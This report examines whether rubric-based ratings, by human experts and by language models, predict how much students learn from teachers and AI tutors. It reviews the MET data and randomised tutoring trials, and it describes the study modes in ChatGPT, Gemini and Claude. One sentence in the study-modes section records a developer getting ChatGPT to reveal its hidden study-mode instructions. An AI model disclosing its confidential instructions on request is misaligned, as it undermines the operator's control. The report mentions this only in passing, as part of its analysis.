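MET found that teachers with higher observation scores had higher value-added on all five of the rubrics it tested, but the link was weak. Guarino and Stacy give the correlations:

| Subject | Observed correlation | Correlation after correcting for noise in value-added |
|---|---|---|
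| Mathematics | 0.09 to 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| English | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

Suppose a head teacher has to choose between two mathematics teachers and knows only their observation scores. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the chance that the teacher with the higher observation score also has the higher value-added is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation. With the corrected mathematics figures, this chance is between 54% and 61%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

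The scores are more useful for comparing groups of teachers at opposite ends of the scale. MET ranked mathematics teachers on the Framework for Teaching, a general rubric with four levels. Pupils of teachers in the top quarter gained about 2.7 months of schooling more than pupils of teachers in the bottom quarter. MET counts 0.25 SD as nine months, so the gap is about 0.075 SD, which would move a pupil only from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. In English, the gap was 0.6 months.

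Observation scores are also noisy. For a single lesson, their reliability was between 0.14 and 0.37, depending on the rubric. Few raters were consistently harsh or lenient, but they often disagreed about a particular lesson, and the same teacher's lessons varied a lot. Averaging four lessons raised the reliability to between 0.39 and 0.67. Guarino and Stacy calculated that a teacher who is one standard deviation better than average has a 22% chance of a below-average score at a reliability of 0.37, and still has about an 8% chance at 0.67.

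Noise in the observation scores explains only part of the weak correlation. At a reliability of 0.67, the attenuation formula implies that perfectly reliable observation would raise the correlation by about a fifth, so even a correlation of 0.34 would rise only to about 0.42. The rubric scores don't capture most of the difference between teachers with high and low value-added.

When the MET project combined the Framework for Teaching with a survey of pupils' classroom experience, the gap in pupils' mathematics progress between the top and bottom quarters of teachers grew from 2.6 months to 4.8. (The brief gives the gap for the rubric alone as both 2.6 and 2.7 months.) Adding teachers' value-added scores from another class raised it to 7.6 months, which is less surprising because it uses past learning gains to predict later ones. The survey result suggests that student ratings can add information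 to a rubric. But these pupils had spent months with the teacher and answered detailed questions, so their answers carried more information than a thumbs-up after one chatbot reply.

### Which behaviours and which tests

Gill, Shoji and colleagues (2016), in *The content, predictive power, and potential bias*, used the MET data to find which parts of the rubrics were most closely related to value-added. They grouped the items into dimensions and had scores for seven, all of which were related to value-added. Classroom management had the strongest and most consistent link.

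The MET results are hard to apply to AI tutors. An AI tutor may have to keep one student on task, but it doesn't have to keep order in a class of 25. A rubric for AI tutors that leaves out classroom management loses the part that best predicted learning in schools. The remaining items, such as questioning and feedback, are more like those in tutoring rubrics.

It is hard to tell which of those items matter most, because MET found that teachers who did well on one tended to do well on all of them. Either good teachers tend to have all of these skills, or observers can't rate the items separately. A developer who improves only one behaviour in an AI tutor, for example by making it ask more questions, doesn't necessarily improve the others.

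Gill and colleagues also found that the makeup of a class affected some of its teacher's scores. In English lessons, teachers with more pupils from ethnic minorities tended to score lower on two of the three rubrics. MET had randomly assigned teachers to classes, so the researchers could separate this effect from the possibility that weaker teachers get different classes. Motivated students can likewise raise an AI tutor's score.

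The choice of test also affects how well a rubric appears to predict pupils' progress. In English, MET's observation scores were more closely related to gains on a test with written answers than to gains on the state tests, which often use multiple-choice questions. *How Well Do Teacher Observations Predict Value-Added?* discusses two possible reasons why the link also varies between districts: some rubrics may match the local test better than others, or the differences may be due to chance.

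Test scores also measure only some of what teachers do for pupils. Blazar (2018), in *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors*, used random assignment to show that teachers affect pupils' behaviour, happiness in class and confidence in mathematics about as much as they affect mathematics scores. Teachers who were good at improving one of these outcomes were often not good at improving another. A rubric that predicts test gains poorly could therefore still predict one of the other outcomes.

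### Sixteen language models as classroom observers

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, published in March 2026, Hardy and Kim tested whether language models could rate teaching in place of human observers, and whether the models' scores would track pupils' learning. They gave 16 models, including Google's LearnLM, short transcripts from the NCTE's mathematics lessons. Each model rated seven aspects of teaching from the CLASS and MQI rubrics, using three kinds of prompt: a basic instruction, a request to reason step by step, and an instruction with extra detail about the rubric. The study produced 103,148 observations.

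Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with the scores that trained experts had given the same lessons after watching the videos. They also compared the ratings with the teacher's value-added for that year, which combined results from the state test and a low-stakes test set by the NCTE.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares lessons two at a time. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

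If a model and the value-added scores put half the pairs of lessons in the same order, tau is 0. A tau of 0.12 means they agree on 56% of pairs, and a tau of −0.12 means 44%. Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gives every lesson a high score can still have a high tau if its order matches that of the value-added scores.

Even the experts' ratings were only weakly related to value-added. The table shows the experts' results for the four aspects in the main analysis, alongside the models' average. For the models' column, Hardy and Kim adjusted value-added for differences between districts, schools, classes and teachers. The two columns use different adjustments, so the signs of the results are easier to compare than their sizes.

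| What the rater scored | Rubric | Experts' tau with value-added | Models' average tau, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | CLASS | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Instructional dialogue | CLASS | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Precision of mathematical language | MQI | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Remediation of student errors | MQI | 0.02 | −0.23 |

The models' averages on the other three aspects (positive climate, teacher explanations, and pupils' questioning and reasoning) were also negative, between −0.12 and −0.21. So on average, the lessons the models rated higher came from teachers whose pupils learned less.

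Elsewhere in the paper, Hardy and Kim give different figures for the experts: 0.11 and 0.03 for the two MQI aspects, and 0.14 and 0.06 for the two CLASS aspects. All are small, and the experts' ratings of remediation passed only five of seven checks for a genuine positive link with value-added. At the table's figure of 0.02, if an expert rated two teachers on how they handled errors, the one rated higher would also have the higher value-added about 51% of the time.

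The models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with value-added, and in many cases their correlation with it was more negative. Some smaller or older models matched value-added slightly better but the experts less well. In these cases, Hardy and Kim often found that the model had ignored the rubric and responded to surface features of the transcript that happened to go with larger gains. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary models built on the same base.

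### Why the models agreed with one another

The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to the experts' ratings. Each model also tended to give a lesson similar scores on different aspects of teaching, even where the experts scored those aspects differently. Hardy and Kim think the models' ratings reflect a shared general idea of what good teaching sounds like. All the models were trained mostly on internet text, which contains almost no real conversation from primary classrooms, so their ratings may be based on how people write about teaching.

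This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by including models with very different training data. Some of the agreement also has simpler causes. The models all read the same transcript, while the experts could see the pupils' faces and work. The experts' ratings also contain more random error, which lowers their correlation with anything. Missing video can't be the whole explanation, because Hardy and Kim used results from smaller language models, built specifically for scoring these classrooms, to check that transcripts contain enough information for better alignment.

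In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human CLASS raters on 87 recordings from Hong Kong kindergartens. GPT-5 agreed with the raters more on emotional support than on instructional support, though it did well on one part of instructional support, the quality of feedback. The researchers had expected the closest agreement on instructional support, because so much of it is verbal. They recommend using the model for preliminary screening. They did not measure what the children learned.

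### Why combining models made things worse

A developer who doesn't trust one AI judge may average the scores of several. Hardy and Kim tried two versions of this. One gave more weight to models that did better on tests of teaching knowledge, and the other kept only lessons that three models rated the same. For remediation of student errors, the typical tau with value-added was about −0.15 for single models and −0.28 for the weighted groups. For behaviour management, tau was below −0.2 for the unanimous groups.

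Averaging scores from several AI judges can't remove a bias they share, just as it couldn't for Google's expert raters. Suppose that half the variance in each model's scores comes from a shared preference and the rest is independent noise, and that the shared preference has a correlation of −0.30 with learning. One model's scores would then have a correlation with learning of −0.30 × √0.5, or about −0.21. Averaging three models' scores would cut the noise variance to a third and move the correlation to −0.30 × √0.75, or about −0.26. Adding more models would bring it closer to −0.30. Averaging would improve the scores if the shared preference were a good guide to learning.

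Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a tutoring benchmark's scores are right. It shows that the scores are stable, which is useful, but the judges may all be rewarding the same irrelevant feature.

### What model and prompt choice can change

Hardy and Kim also asked how much a developer could gain by switching models or rewriting the prompt. They calculated each rating's error as the squared difference between the model's standardised score and the teacher's standardised value-added, then divided the variation in these errors among its possible sources. The choice of model accounted for 7% of the variation, the choice of prompt for 2%, and particular pairings of model and prompt for another 2%.

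No model or prompt was reliably much better than the others, so switching between them is unlikely to fix the problem. But the shares measure differences in error, not its overall size. If all 16 models were equally bad, the model's share would be 0. These figures don't rule out that a model trained on learning outcomes would do much better.

Changing the model or prompt still changes the scores of individual lessons. Larger shares of the variation in scores came from combinations of model, aspect and transcript (0.19) and of model, prompt and transcript (0.14). One model might score a discussion of fractions less accurately than another, but score the next transcript more accurately. A developer who tries a new prompt on a few transcripts could easily see an improvement that disappears on others.

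The estimate for prompts is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.58, and the study used only three kinds of prompt. Hardy and Kim take this as a sign that prompts are brittle and can occasionally add a lot of error.

### How far the result carries

A value-added score covers a teacher's whole year, while a transcript covers a few minutes of one lesson. Even good teachers have bad lessons, so nobody could accurately predict the score from the transcript. Hardy and Kim compare the task to predicting a baseball pitcher's season from a few innings. This mismatch is a good reason to expect small correlations, and it probably explains much of why the experts did poorly.

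Random noise doesn't explain the negative correlations, because it pulls a correlation towards zero and can't consistently push it below. The models' results are also surprisingly strong for such short transcripts. With a tau of −0.15, a school that reversed the models' ratings of remediation would pick the one of two teachers with higher value-added 57.5% of the time, which is better than the experts did on that aspect. Something systematic must be linking the transcripts that models rate highly to lower gains, at least in this sample.

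The models may reward the wrong behaviour, or they may reward good behaviour that is more common in difficult classes. A teacher can show skill in correcting misunderstandings only if pupils reveal some, and a class with many misunderstandings may also make less progress that year. Value-added measures adjust for pupils' earlier results, but they can't adjust for everything that makes a class hard to teach.

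The 16 models' results are also not independent, because all the models rated the same lessons, and an unusual feature of those lessons could have skewed all the ratings in the same direction. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that the transcripts may contain hidden confounders, and they ran the adjusted analysis to deal with this. The adjustment made the average results clearly negative on every aspect. But it also removed differences related to teachers' knowledge of mathematics and of common misconceptions, which are among the ways a better teacher gets better results. The adjusted figures therefore measure something narrower than whether the models can recognise an effective teacher.

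Rubrics could work better or worse for tutoring than for classroom teaching. A tutoring transcript contains nearly everything the tutor and student said to each other, while a classroom transcript misses most of what 25 pupils are doing. A test straight after a tutoring session would also match the transcript much more closely than a year's value-added does. AI tutors may differ more than trained teachers do, since one may give every answer and another may refuse to, and larger differences would be easier to detect with a rubric. A tutoring rubric might therefore predict learning even though the classroom correlations are weak. But those correlations show that trained observers can score teachers carefully with a respected rubric and still learn little about whose pupils will progress most, so the makers of a tutoring rubric need their own evidence.

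### Human tutors and struggling students

Researchers have looked for that evidence by counting what human tutors do and comparing the counts with what students learn. These comparisons can mislead because tutors respond to students. A tutor gives more hints to someone who is stuck, and students who are often stuck tend to learn less, so hints can appear harmful even when they help.

Suppose, for example, that every extra hint adds half a point to a student's learning gain. Struggling students gain 4 points if they receive 8 hints and 6 points if they receive 12. Confident students gain 7.5 points if they receive 1 hint and 8.5 if they receive 3. More hints go with more learning in both groups. Across all the students, however, those who receive 8 or 12 hints gain less than those who receive 1 or 3. A researcher who ignored the students' starting points would wrongly conclude that tutors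 should stop giving hints.

In a 2006 study of what tutors and students say in spoken physics tutoring, Diane Litman and Kate Forbes-Riley found that students with a human tutor learned less when the tutor made more attempts to direct the conversation. The tutor may have been taking over too much, or may have stepped in because those students were lost. With a computer tutor, questions that called for reasoning were associated with more learning. Neither result shows how much the same student would have learned if the tutor had behaved differently.

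Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring a tutor only when the situation calls for a particular response. Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, did this with 86 undergraduates who taught mathematics online to middle-school students. A language model checked each session for these situations, such as a student's error, and if it found one, judged how the tutor handled it. Tutors who scored one standard deviation higher in training lessons scored on average 0.25 SD higher in real sessions.

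The scoring still depends on a theory of good tutoring. Under the rule for errors, a tutor gets credit for asking the student to explain or think again, but not for pointing out the mistake directly. Thomas and colleagues did not measure the students' gains, so the study shows that tutors can apply the recommended behaviour in real sessions, but not whether it helps. Scoring by opportunity also does not fully account for differences in difficulty, because an error from a student who has slipped is easier to deal with than one from a student who has misunderstood the topic.

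A better test is to change what tutors do. In the second of two studies in *Learning from Human Tutoring* (2001), Michelene Chi and colleagues told tutors teaching the human circulatory system to prompt students instead of explaining or giving feedback. The students participated more actively and did more of the thinking, which many AI tutoring rubrics reward, but they learned about as much as students whose tutors had been free to explain.

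## Randomised trials: what happened when carefully designed tutors met a test

Researchers can change an AI tutor's behaviour in every conversation with one new instruction, so they can randomly assign students to different versions of a tutor and test them afterwards. The trials so far have rarely included rubric scores for the tutor, so most of them can't show whether those scores correlate with learning. But they can show whether tutors built to meet rubric criteria helped students who later had to work alone, and how much the results depended on factors that don't appear in transcripts.

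### Withholding the answer in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of the rule against giving away answers, a trial with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades.

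The researchers randomly assigned the classes to three kinds of help during practice. The control classes had only their notes and textbooks. Other classes had GPT Base, a plain chat window where GPT-4's prompt contained the current problem and an instruction to help as a tutor. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same window but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its prompt also included the correct solution, common student mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them.

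An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores. Each tutor's score here is the control group's average plus the tutor's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, a loss of about 0.2 SD, and students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as it. A developer who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both tutors worked.

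A rubric would almost certainly have scored GPT Tutor above GPT Base, and students who used GPT Tutor did better on the exam. But high rubric scores might have persuaded a school that GPT Tutor was worth buying, and the trial found no evidence that students learned more with it than with a textbook. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about −0.11 to +0.08 SD, which is consistent with a small gain but not a large one. Rubrics can compare tutors with one another but not with studying alone, because a student working from her notes produces no transcript to score.

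The trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because GPT Tutor also had the solutions, which GPT Base lacked. Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students who used GPT Base might have done poorly on the exam because they had copied faulty methods.

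The researchers checked this by estimating how the results varied with GPT Base's error rate. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points and GPT Tutor by 34. On the matching exam problems, the estimated effects were −3.5 points for GPT Base and +2.9 for GPT Tutor. Neither effect is clearly different from zero, but the gap between them is slightly larger than the 5-point gap in the main results. Wrong answers therefore probably don't explain why students who used GPT Base did worse.

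It is more likely that students let GPT Base do the work. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most of them asked it for the answer. In the Berkeley programming logs, students made more correct edits after a tutor gave the answer away, but the logs couldn't show what they had learned. The Turkish exam is a good reason not to treat such edits as evidence of learning. However, the teachers' notes on common mistakes may also have helped GPT Tutor's students. A future trial could give both tutors the same notes and tell only one of them to withhold the answer.

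The students' own judgements were too optimistic. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the control group, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the team had tested only one tool, with fairly simple instructions, and that long-term learning needed much more work. In this trial, students took the exam straight after the practice.

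### Human tutors who gave away fewer answers

A trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that suggests replies to human tutors during online sessions, also supports the rule against giving answers. Students whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, according to the National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026). Among students of lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Tutors with the system also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026).

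Here the behaviour and the learning improved together, which is the sort of evidence Fleming and DeMets wanted for surrogates. But this is a single comparison, and the suggestions may have helped in other ways, such as by giving tutors a clearer explanation to use. In Chi's experiment, students didn't learn more when tutors prompted them instead of explaining. Both results could hold if guiding questions help only when they are good, which is hard to judge by counting them.

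### LearnLM with a teacher checking every message

Google's expert panels had favoured LearnLM as a tutor, but the students it taught were role-played and had nothing to learn. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools, which ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. The pupils already used Eedi for an hour a week in their mathematics lessons. Eedi sets short units of multiple-choice questions and offers help when a pupil gets the first question wrong.

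Google and Eedi randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints and 74 to tutoring by text chat. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group needed help, the platform randomly chose between a human tutor and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, with instructions to ask Socratic questions and not to reveal the answer. The supervising tutor could approve, edit or replace each message before the pupil saw it.

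| Success rate | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two measures hardly distinguish LearnLM from the human tutors, because almost all pupils who chatted with either eventually succeeded. Performance on the next topic is a better test, because pupils had to start it without help.

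LearnLM's lead there was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. (Given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range.) Google and Eedi estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better than a human tutor alone. This is encouraging, but the data are also compatible with no difference or a slight disadvantage. The evidence that supervised LearnLM was better than a written hint is much stronger.

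Because tutors supervised LearnLM, this trial can't show what it would have achieved alone. It drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 76.4% of them unchanged or with one or two characters changed, often an emoji. A later review found only five factual errors. But when tutors did step in, 44.3% of their edits adjusted the pace to avoid frustrating the pupil, which is about a tenth of all drafts. One tutor described pupils who got frustrated and lost all interest in the question until she overrode the model.

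Those edits matter for rubrics because they corrected a behaviour that many rubrics reward. LearnLM's drafts kept asking pupils to explain their thinking, sometimes after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Google's role-players had to continue anyway, but in the British classrooms a teacher noticed the problem and edited the drafts, so the 66.2% includes the benefit of her judgement.

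All five tutors the researchers interviewed mentioned LearnLM's Socratic questions, and several said they had learned from them. The questions may be why pupils did better on the next topic. But a supervised session also combined ideas from two sources, and the trial had no version of LearnLM that explained things directly. If tutors began asking such questions in the sessions they taught alone, the measured difference would be smaller than the true one.

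The platform randomly chose the kind of tutor for each session, so the same pupil could have LearnLM on one topic and a human on the next. This let the team compare the two with few pupils, but not measure the effect of spending weeks with one tutor. The next-topic question also shows little about how long the learning lasted.

### An AI tutor against a well-taught class

The most impressive result for an AI tutor comes from a trial in an introductory physics course at Harvard, published by Gregory Kestin and colleagues in 2025. The trial compared the tutor with active classes, which was a demanding comparison because students in the earlier Harvard experiment had learned more from such classes than from lectures.

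According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers randomly assigned fewer than 200 students to learn a topic either in class or at home with the AI tutor, then swapped the groups the next week. Short tests before and after each lesson showed that students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, in less time. They also felt more engaged and motivated, so in this trial their opinions agreed with the test results.

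Kestin credits his team's design of the tutor. The team instructed it to write no more than a few sentences, reveal one step at a time, and have students try a step before it gave the answer. An expert rater using Google's five principles would probably have rewarded all of this under active learning and cognitive load. But no group used the same chatbot without these instructions, so the trial can't show how much they contributed. The tutor also had the correct solutions and the feedback that Kestin had planned to give in class. Students at home each had a tutor to themselves, while in class they shared the instructor.

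The home sessions also took place at set times, and someone supervised them over Zoom, so the result applies to students who work with the tutor for the whole lesson. Students took the tests immediately afterwards. The result is good evidence that an AI tutor can teach a prepared lesson very well to able and motivated students. Kestin thinks the technology is weaker at tutoring that depends on knowing a student well.

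### More learning from the same tutor

Tutoring includes choosing problems as well as writing messages. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, varied how problems were chosen but gave every student the same chatbot. The team, led from the University of Pennsylvania, ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025. The chatbot was instructed not to give answers until the student had made a substantial effort.

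The researchers randomly assigned students to practise on either a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or an adaptive one. The adaptive system estimates how well a student performs at the start of a topic, how quickly she improves and how good she could become. After each problem, it updates these estimates using evidence such as the number of serious attempts she needed and the quality of her conversation with the chatbot. It then simulates many possible sequences, picks the one that should leave her performing best, and gives her a problem at the difficulty that sequence starts with.

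At the end of the course, the students took a written exam in person, without digital devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained about 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

The chatbot had the same instructions in both groups, so no teaching rubric applied to those instructions could have predicted this difference. An AI judge also scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 for how productive the conversations were, giving more credit when students asked for explanations and less when they asked for answers. The adaptive group's conversations scored significantly higher. A developer who used this score to measure the tutor would have thought the tutor had improved, but the change was in the problems students were working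 on.

The reason the adaptive sequence helped is less certain. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, and students' time on the platform and number of attempts statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this doesn't prove that engagement caused the gain, because the trial didn't randomise how hard students worked. The adaptive group also received harder problems on average. The team argues that difficulty alone can't explain the result, but its evidence comes from only 28 students in an earlier pilot.

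A Tennessee trial also suggests that the benefit of an AI tutor depends on how the rest of the platform works. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied more than 6,000 middle-school students on a practice platform called NUMI. They randomly gave some students an AI tutor that avoided direct answers and others the same platform without AI, so the trial isolates the effect of the tutoring conversation unusually well. Separately, they applied a "mastery" rule that required some students to get three questions in a row right before moving on, while others could move on more freely.

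The mastery rule made students answer almost five more questions in the first exercise but didn't clearly improve their results a week later. The AI tutor slowed students down, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. Students with both the tutor and the mastery rule scored about 3 percentage points higher on the delayed question about the first exercise than students with the rule alone. This difference was only marginally significant, though it was roughly as large as the gain from practising the topic at all. The tutor made essentially no difference on a similar question students had not practised.

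Oreopoulos and colleagues had expected that requiring three correct answers in a row would make students use the tutor properly. A student who can skip ahead after an error has little reason to work through an explanation, but under this rule the student will soon have to solve another problem alone. This is plausible, and it means the same reply could help students more on a platform with such a rule than on one without it.

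### When students don't ask for help

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest test so far, a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo was set to coach students instead of giving answers.

Students in those grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD more over a school year than students in the other grades, who had their usual remedial lessons. The estimated gain from a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD in the second year. But Oreopoulos and Low found that students would probably have gained about as much from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. The trial can't separate Khanmigo's effect from that of the rest of the program, and most of the comparison schools used other practice software.

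Students used the tutor little in the second year, according to usage records. Although 96% tried it, the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students did not write to the tutor more often.

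If a tutor affects only the students or moments in which they use it, its overall effect is roughly

$$\text{effect of offering the tutor} = \text{share of use} \times \text{effect when used}$$

Suppose experts using a rubric correctly rate tutor A's conversations above tutor B's. If students used the tutor after every mistake, A would raise their scores by 0.30 SD and B by 0.20 SD (both effects are invented). But if students turn to A after 17% of their mistakes and to B after 40%, A would raise scores by about 0.05 SD and B by 0.08 SD, assuming the benefit rises in proportion to use. The experts' ratings would then favour the tutor that helps students less.

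Students often make little use of AI tutors. In a pair of trials in two American school districts, 40% to 47% of the elementary students left to use an AI reading tutor on their own never opened it, according to the National Student Support Accelerator. Those who did open it averaged two to five minutes a week. Regular check-ins from a person raised use, but reading achievement didn't improve. Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University, says in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) that AI can't guarantee the attendance and sustained effort that successful tutoring needs.

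Some designs seem to do better. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor they could talk to aloud. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects that students liked speaking to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Teachers also chose which problems to assign. Regular users scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. However, this wasn't a randomised trial, and more motivated students may have used Goblins more.

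### Lower grades at Maryland

Liu also led a trial at the University of Maryland that had a much worse result. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors would add an AI assistant to their course website. The assistant used GPT-4o and could draw on materials the instructor selected.

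When the researchers compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those with the assistant, and participation in online activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower. Both effects are very large. Across all the courses, participation was lower by a similar amount and grades were 0.29 SD lower. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, shows that the evidence for this grade estimate is weaker (P < 0.10).

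The obvious explanation is that time with the assistant replaces study that would have taught the student more. In sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant also viewed fewer course pages and were active on fewer days. Liu and colleagues expected some of this, because a student who asks the assistant about a deadline doesn't need to look it up. Missing quizzes and discussions is more serious. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

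However, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had only one session. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, an average drop of 0.29 SD among all students offered it implies that using it lowered grades by 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 SD. That would take an average student down to around the 3rd percentile, often after a single session, which is not believable. Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings on these grounds alone.

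Access could have lowered grades among students who never opened the assistant, because instructors might have changed how they taught, or an official chatbot might have made students feel freer to use other ones. Liu and colleagues say that readers should consider the wider use of AI at the university. But these effects would have to be large to produce a drop of this size, and the low use is hard to reconcile with any simple displacement explanation.

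Chance differences between instructors could also explain the result. The researchers randomised 30 instructors rather than the 2,379 students, and two people teaching the same course may grade differently or set different numbers of online activities. Suppose a fifth of the variation in grades comes from differences between instructors. With 15 instructors in each group, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.33 SD, compared with ±0.08 SD if students had been randomised individually. Comparing instructors within the same course should narrow the margin, but a few unusually strict graders could still change the result a lot.

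The trial also provides little evidence about tutors that withhold answers. Instructors could choose a mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had it switched on at the end of the term. Most of the others kept the default mode, which answers directly. Expert raters would probably have marked the default mode down for that, but too few students used it for the lower grades to support the raters' judgement.

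Displacement is still worth measuring, even if the Maryland trial doesn't establish it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to study textbook material with or without an AI tutor. Some of those with the tutor had to read on their own before they could use it. As the title indicates, the tutor improved learning without reducing students' reading effort. A developer would need to track reading separately to check for displacement, because a chat transcript doesn't show whether the student has read the textbook.

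## Study modes in commercial assistants: what the rubrics shaped

In most of the randomised trials, researchers or teachers chose the tutor, but a student using ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at home decides what kind of help to ask for. Between April and August 2025, the companies behind these assistants each added a study mode, which makes the assistant guide the learner instead of answering at once.

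Anthropic came first, on 2 April, with "learning mode" in a version of Claude for universities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025), Claude may respond to a student's request for a solution by asking "How would you approach this problem?" Daniela Amodei, who co-leads the company, told Fortune (2025) that Claude "will not just write an essay for you".

OpenAI added "study mode" to ChatGPT on 29 July 2025. In *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI promised Socratic questions, hints and quizzes instead of outright answers. Google added "Guided Learning" to Gemini on 6 August 2025. According to Google's *New study tools in the Gemini app* (2025), it takes the learner through a subject step by step instead of giving an answer.

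Students could easily leave all of these modes. OpenAI advertised that users could switch study mode on and off during a conversation, and BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reports that parents had no way to lock a child into it. Guided Learning was a toggle in the box where users type, according to Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students*. Learning mode at first worked only inside Claude's Projects, which group saved conversations around an assignment or topic. Anthropic later opened it to all users as a style in a drop-down menu, as VentureBeat reports, so a student could presumably leave by picking another.

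### Written instructions or training

OpenAI built study mode out of system instructions. On launch day, Simon Willison, a software developer, got ChatGPT to reveal what appeared to be those instructions, and he got the same text using several approaches (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI*). OpenAI chose instructions because it could change them quickly, and accepted that the tutor would sometimes behave inconsistently and make mistakes. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once "iteration and student feedback" had shown what worked.

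Heymans (2025) writes in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that Google set up a team of AI experts, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in 2022, and that the team found better prompting wasn't enough to make a useful learning tool. Google therefore trained LearnLM on examples of teaching, then built the same abilities into Gemini 2.5, the model behind Guided Learning at launch.

The published evidence doesn't settle which company's approach is better. Google's expert raters preferred LearnLM to the Gemini model it was built from, but the role-players had no clear preference, and on MathTutorBench new instructions alone greatly improved GPT-4o's score. A comparison of the two approaches would give one group of students a trained tutor and another group the same base model with good instructions, then test both groups without AI help.

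Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the company built learning mode. Users select the mode from a menu of styles, so it could easily consist of written instructions, but that is an inference.

### What the companies disclosed about experts and rubrics

Google has the best-documented path from a rubric to a product. The LearnLM team used its five teaching principles in both the training data and the scoring, and published the panel results before Google released Guided Learning. Heymans credits LearnLM with enabling the mode and says unnamed educators, students and teaching experts helped design it.

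This shows that the principles influenced Guided Learning, but not that the rubric scores did. The panels rated LearnLM and Gemini 2.5 Pro in role-played lessons, and Google hasn't described any panel result that changed a decision about Guided Learning. In the clearest earlier example of changing how the tutor taught, the team made LearnLM-Tutor ask fewer needless questions because users had complained.

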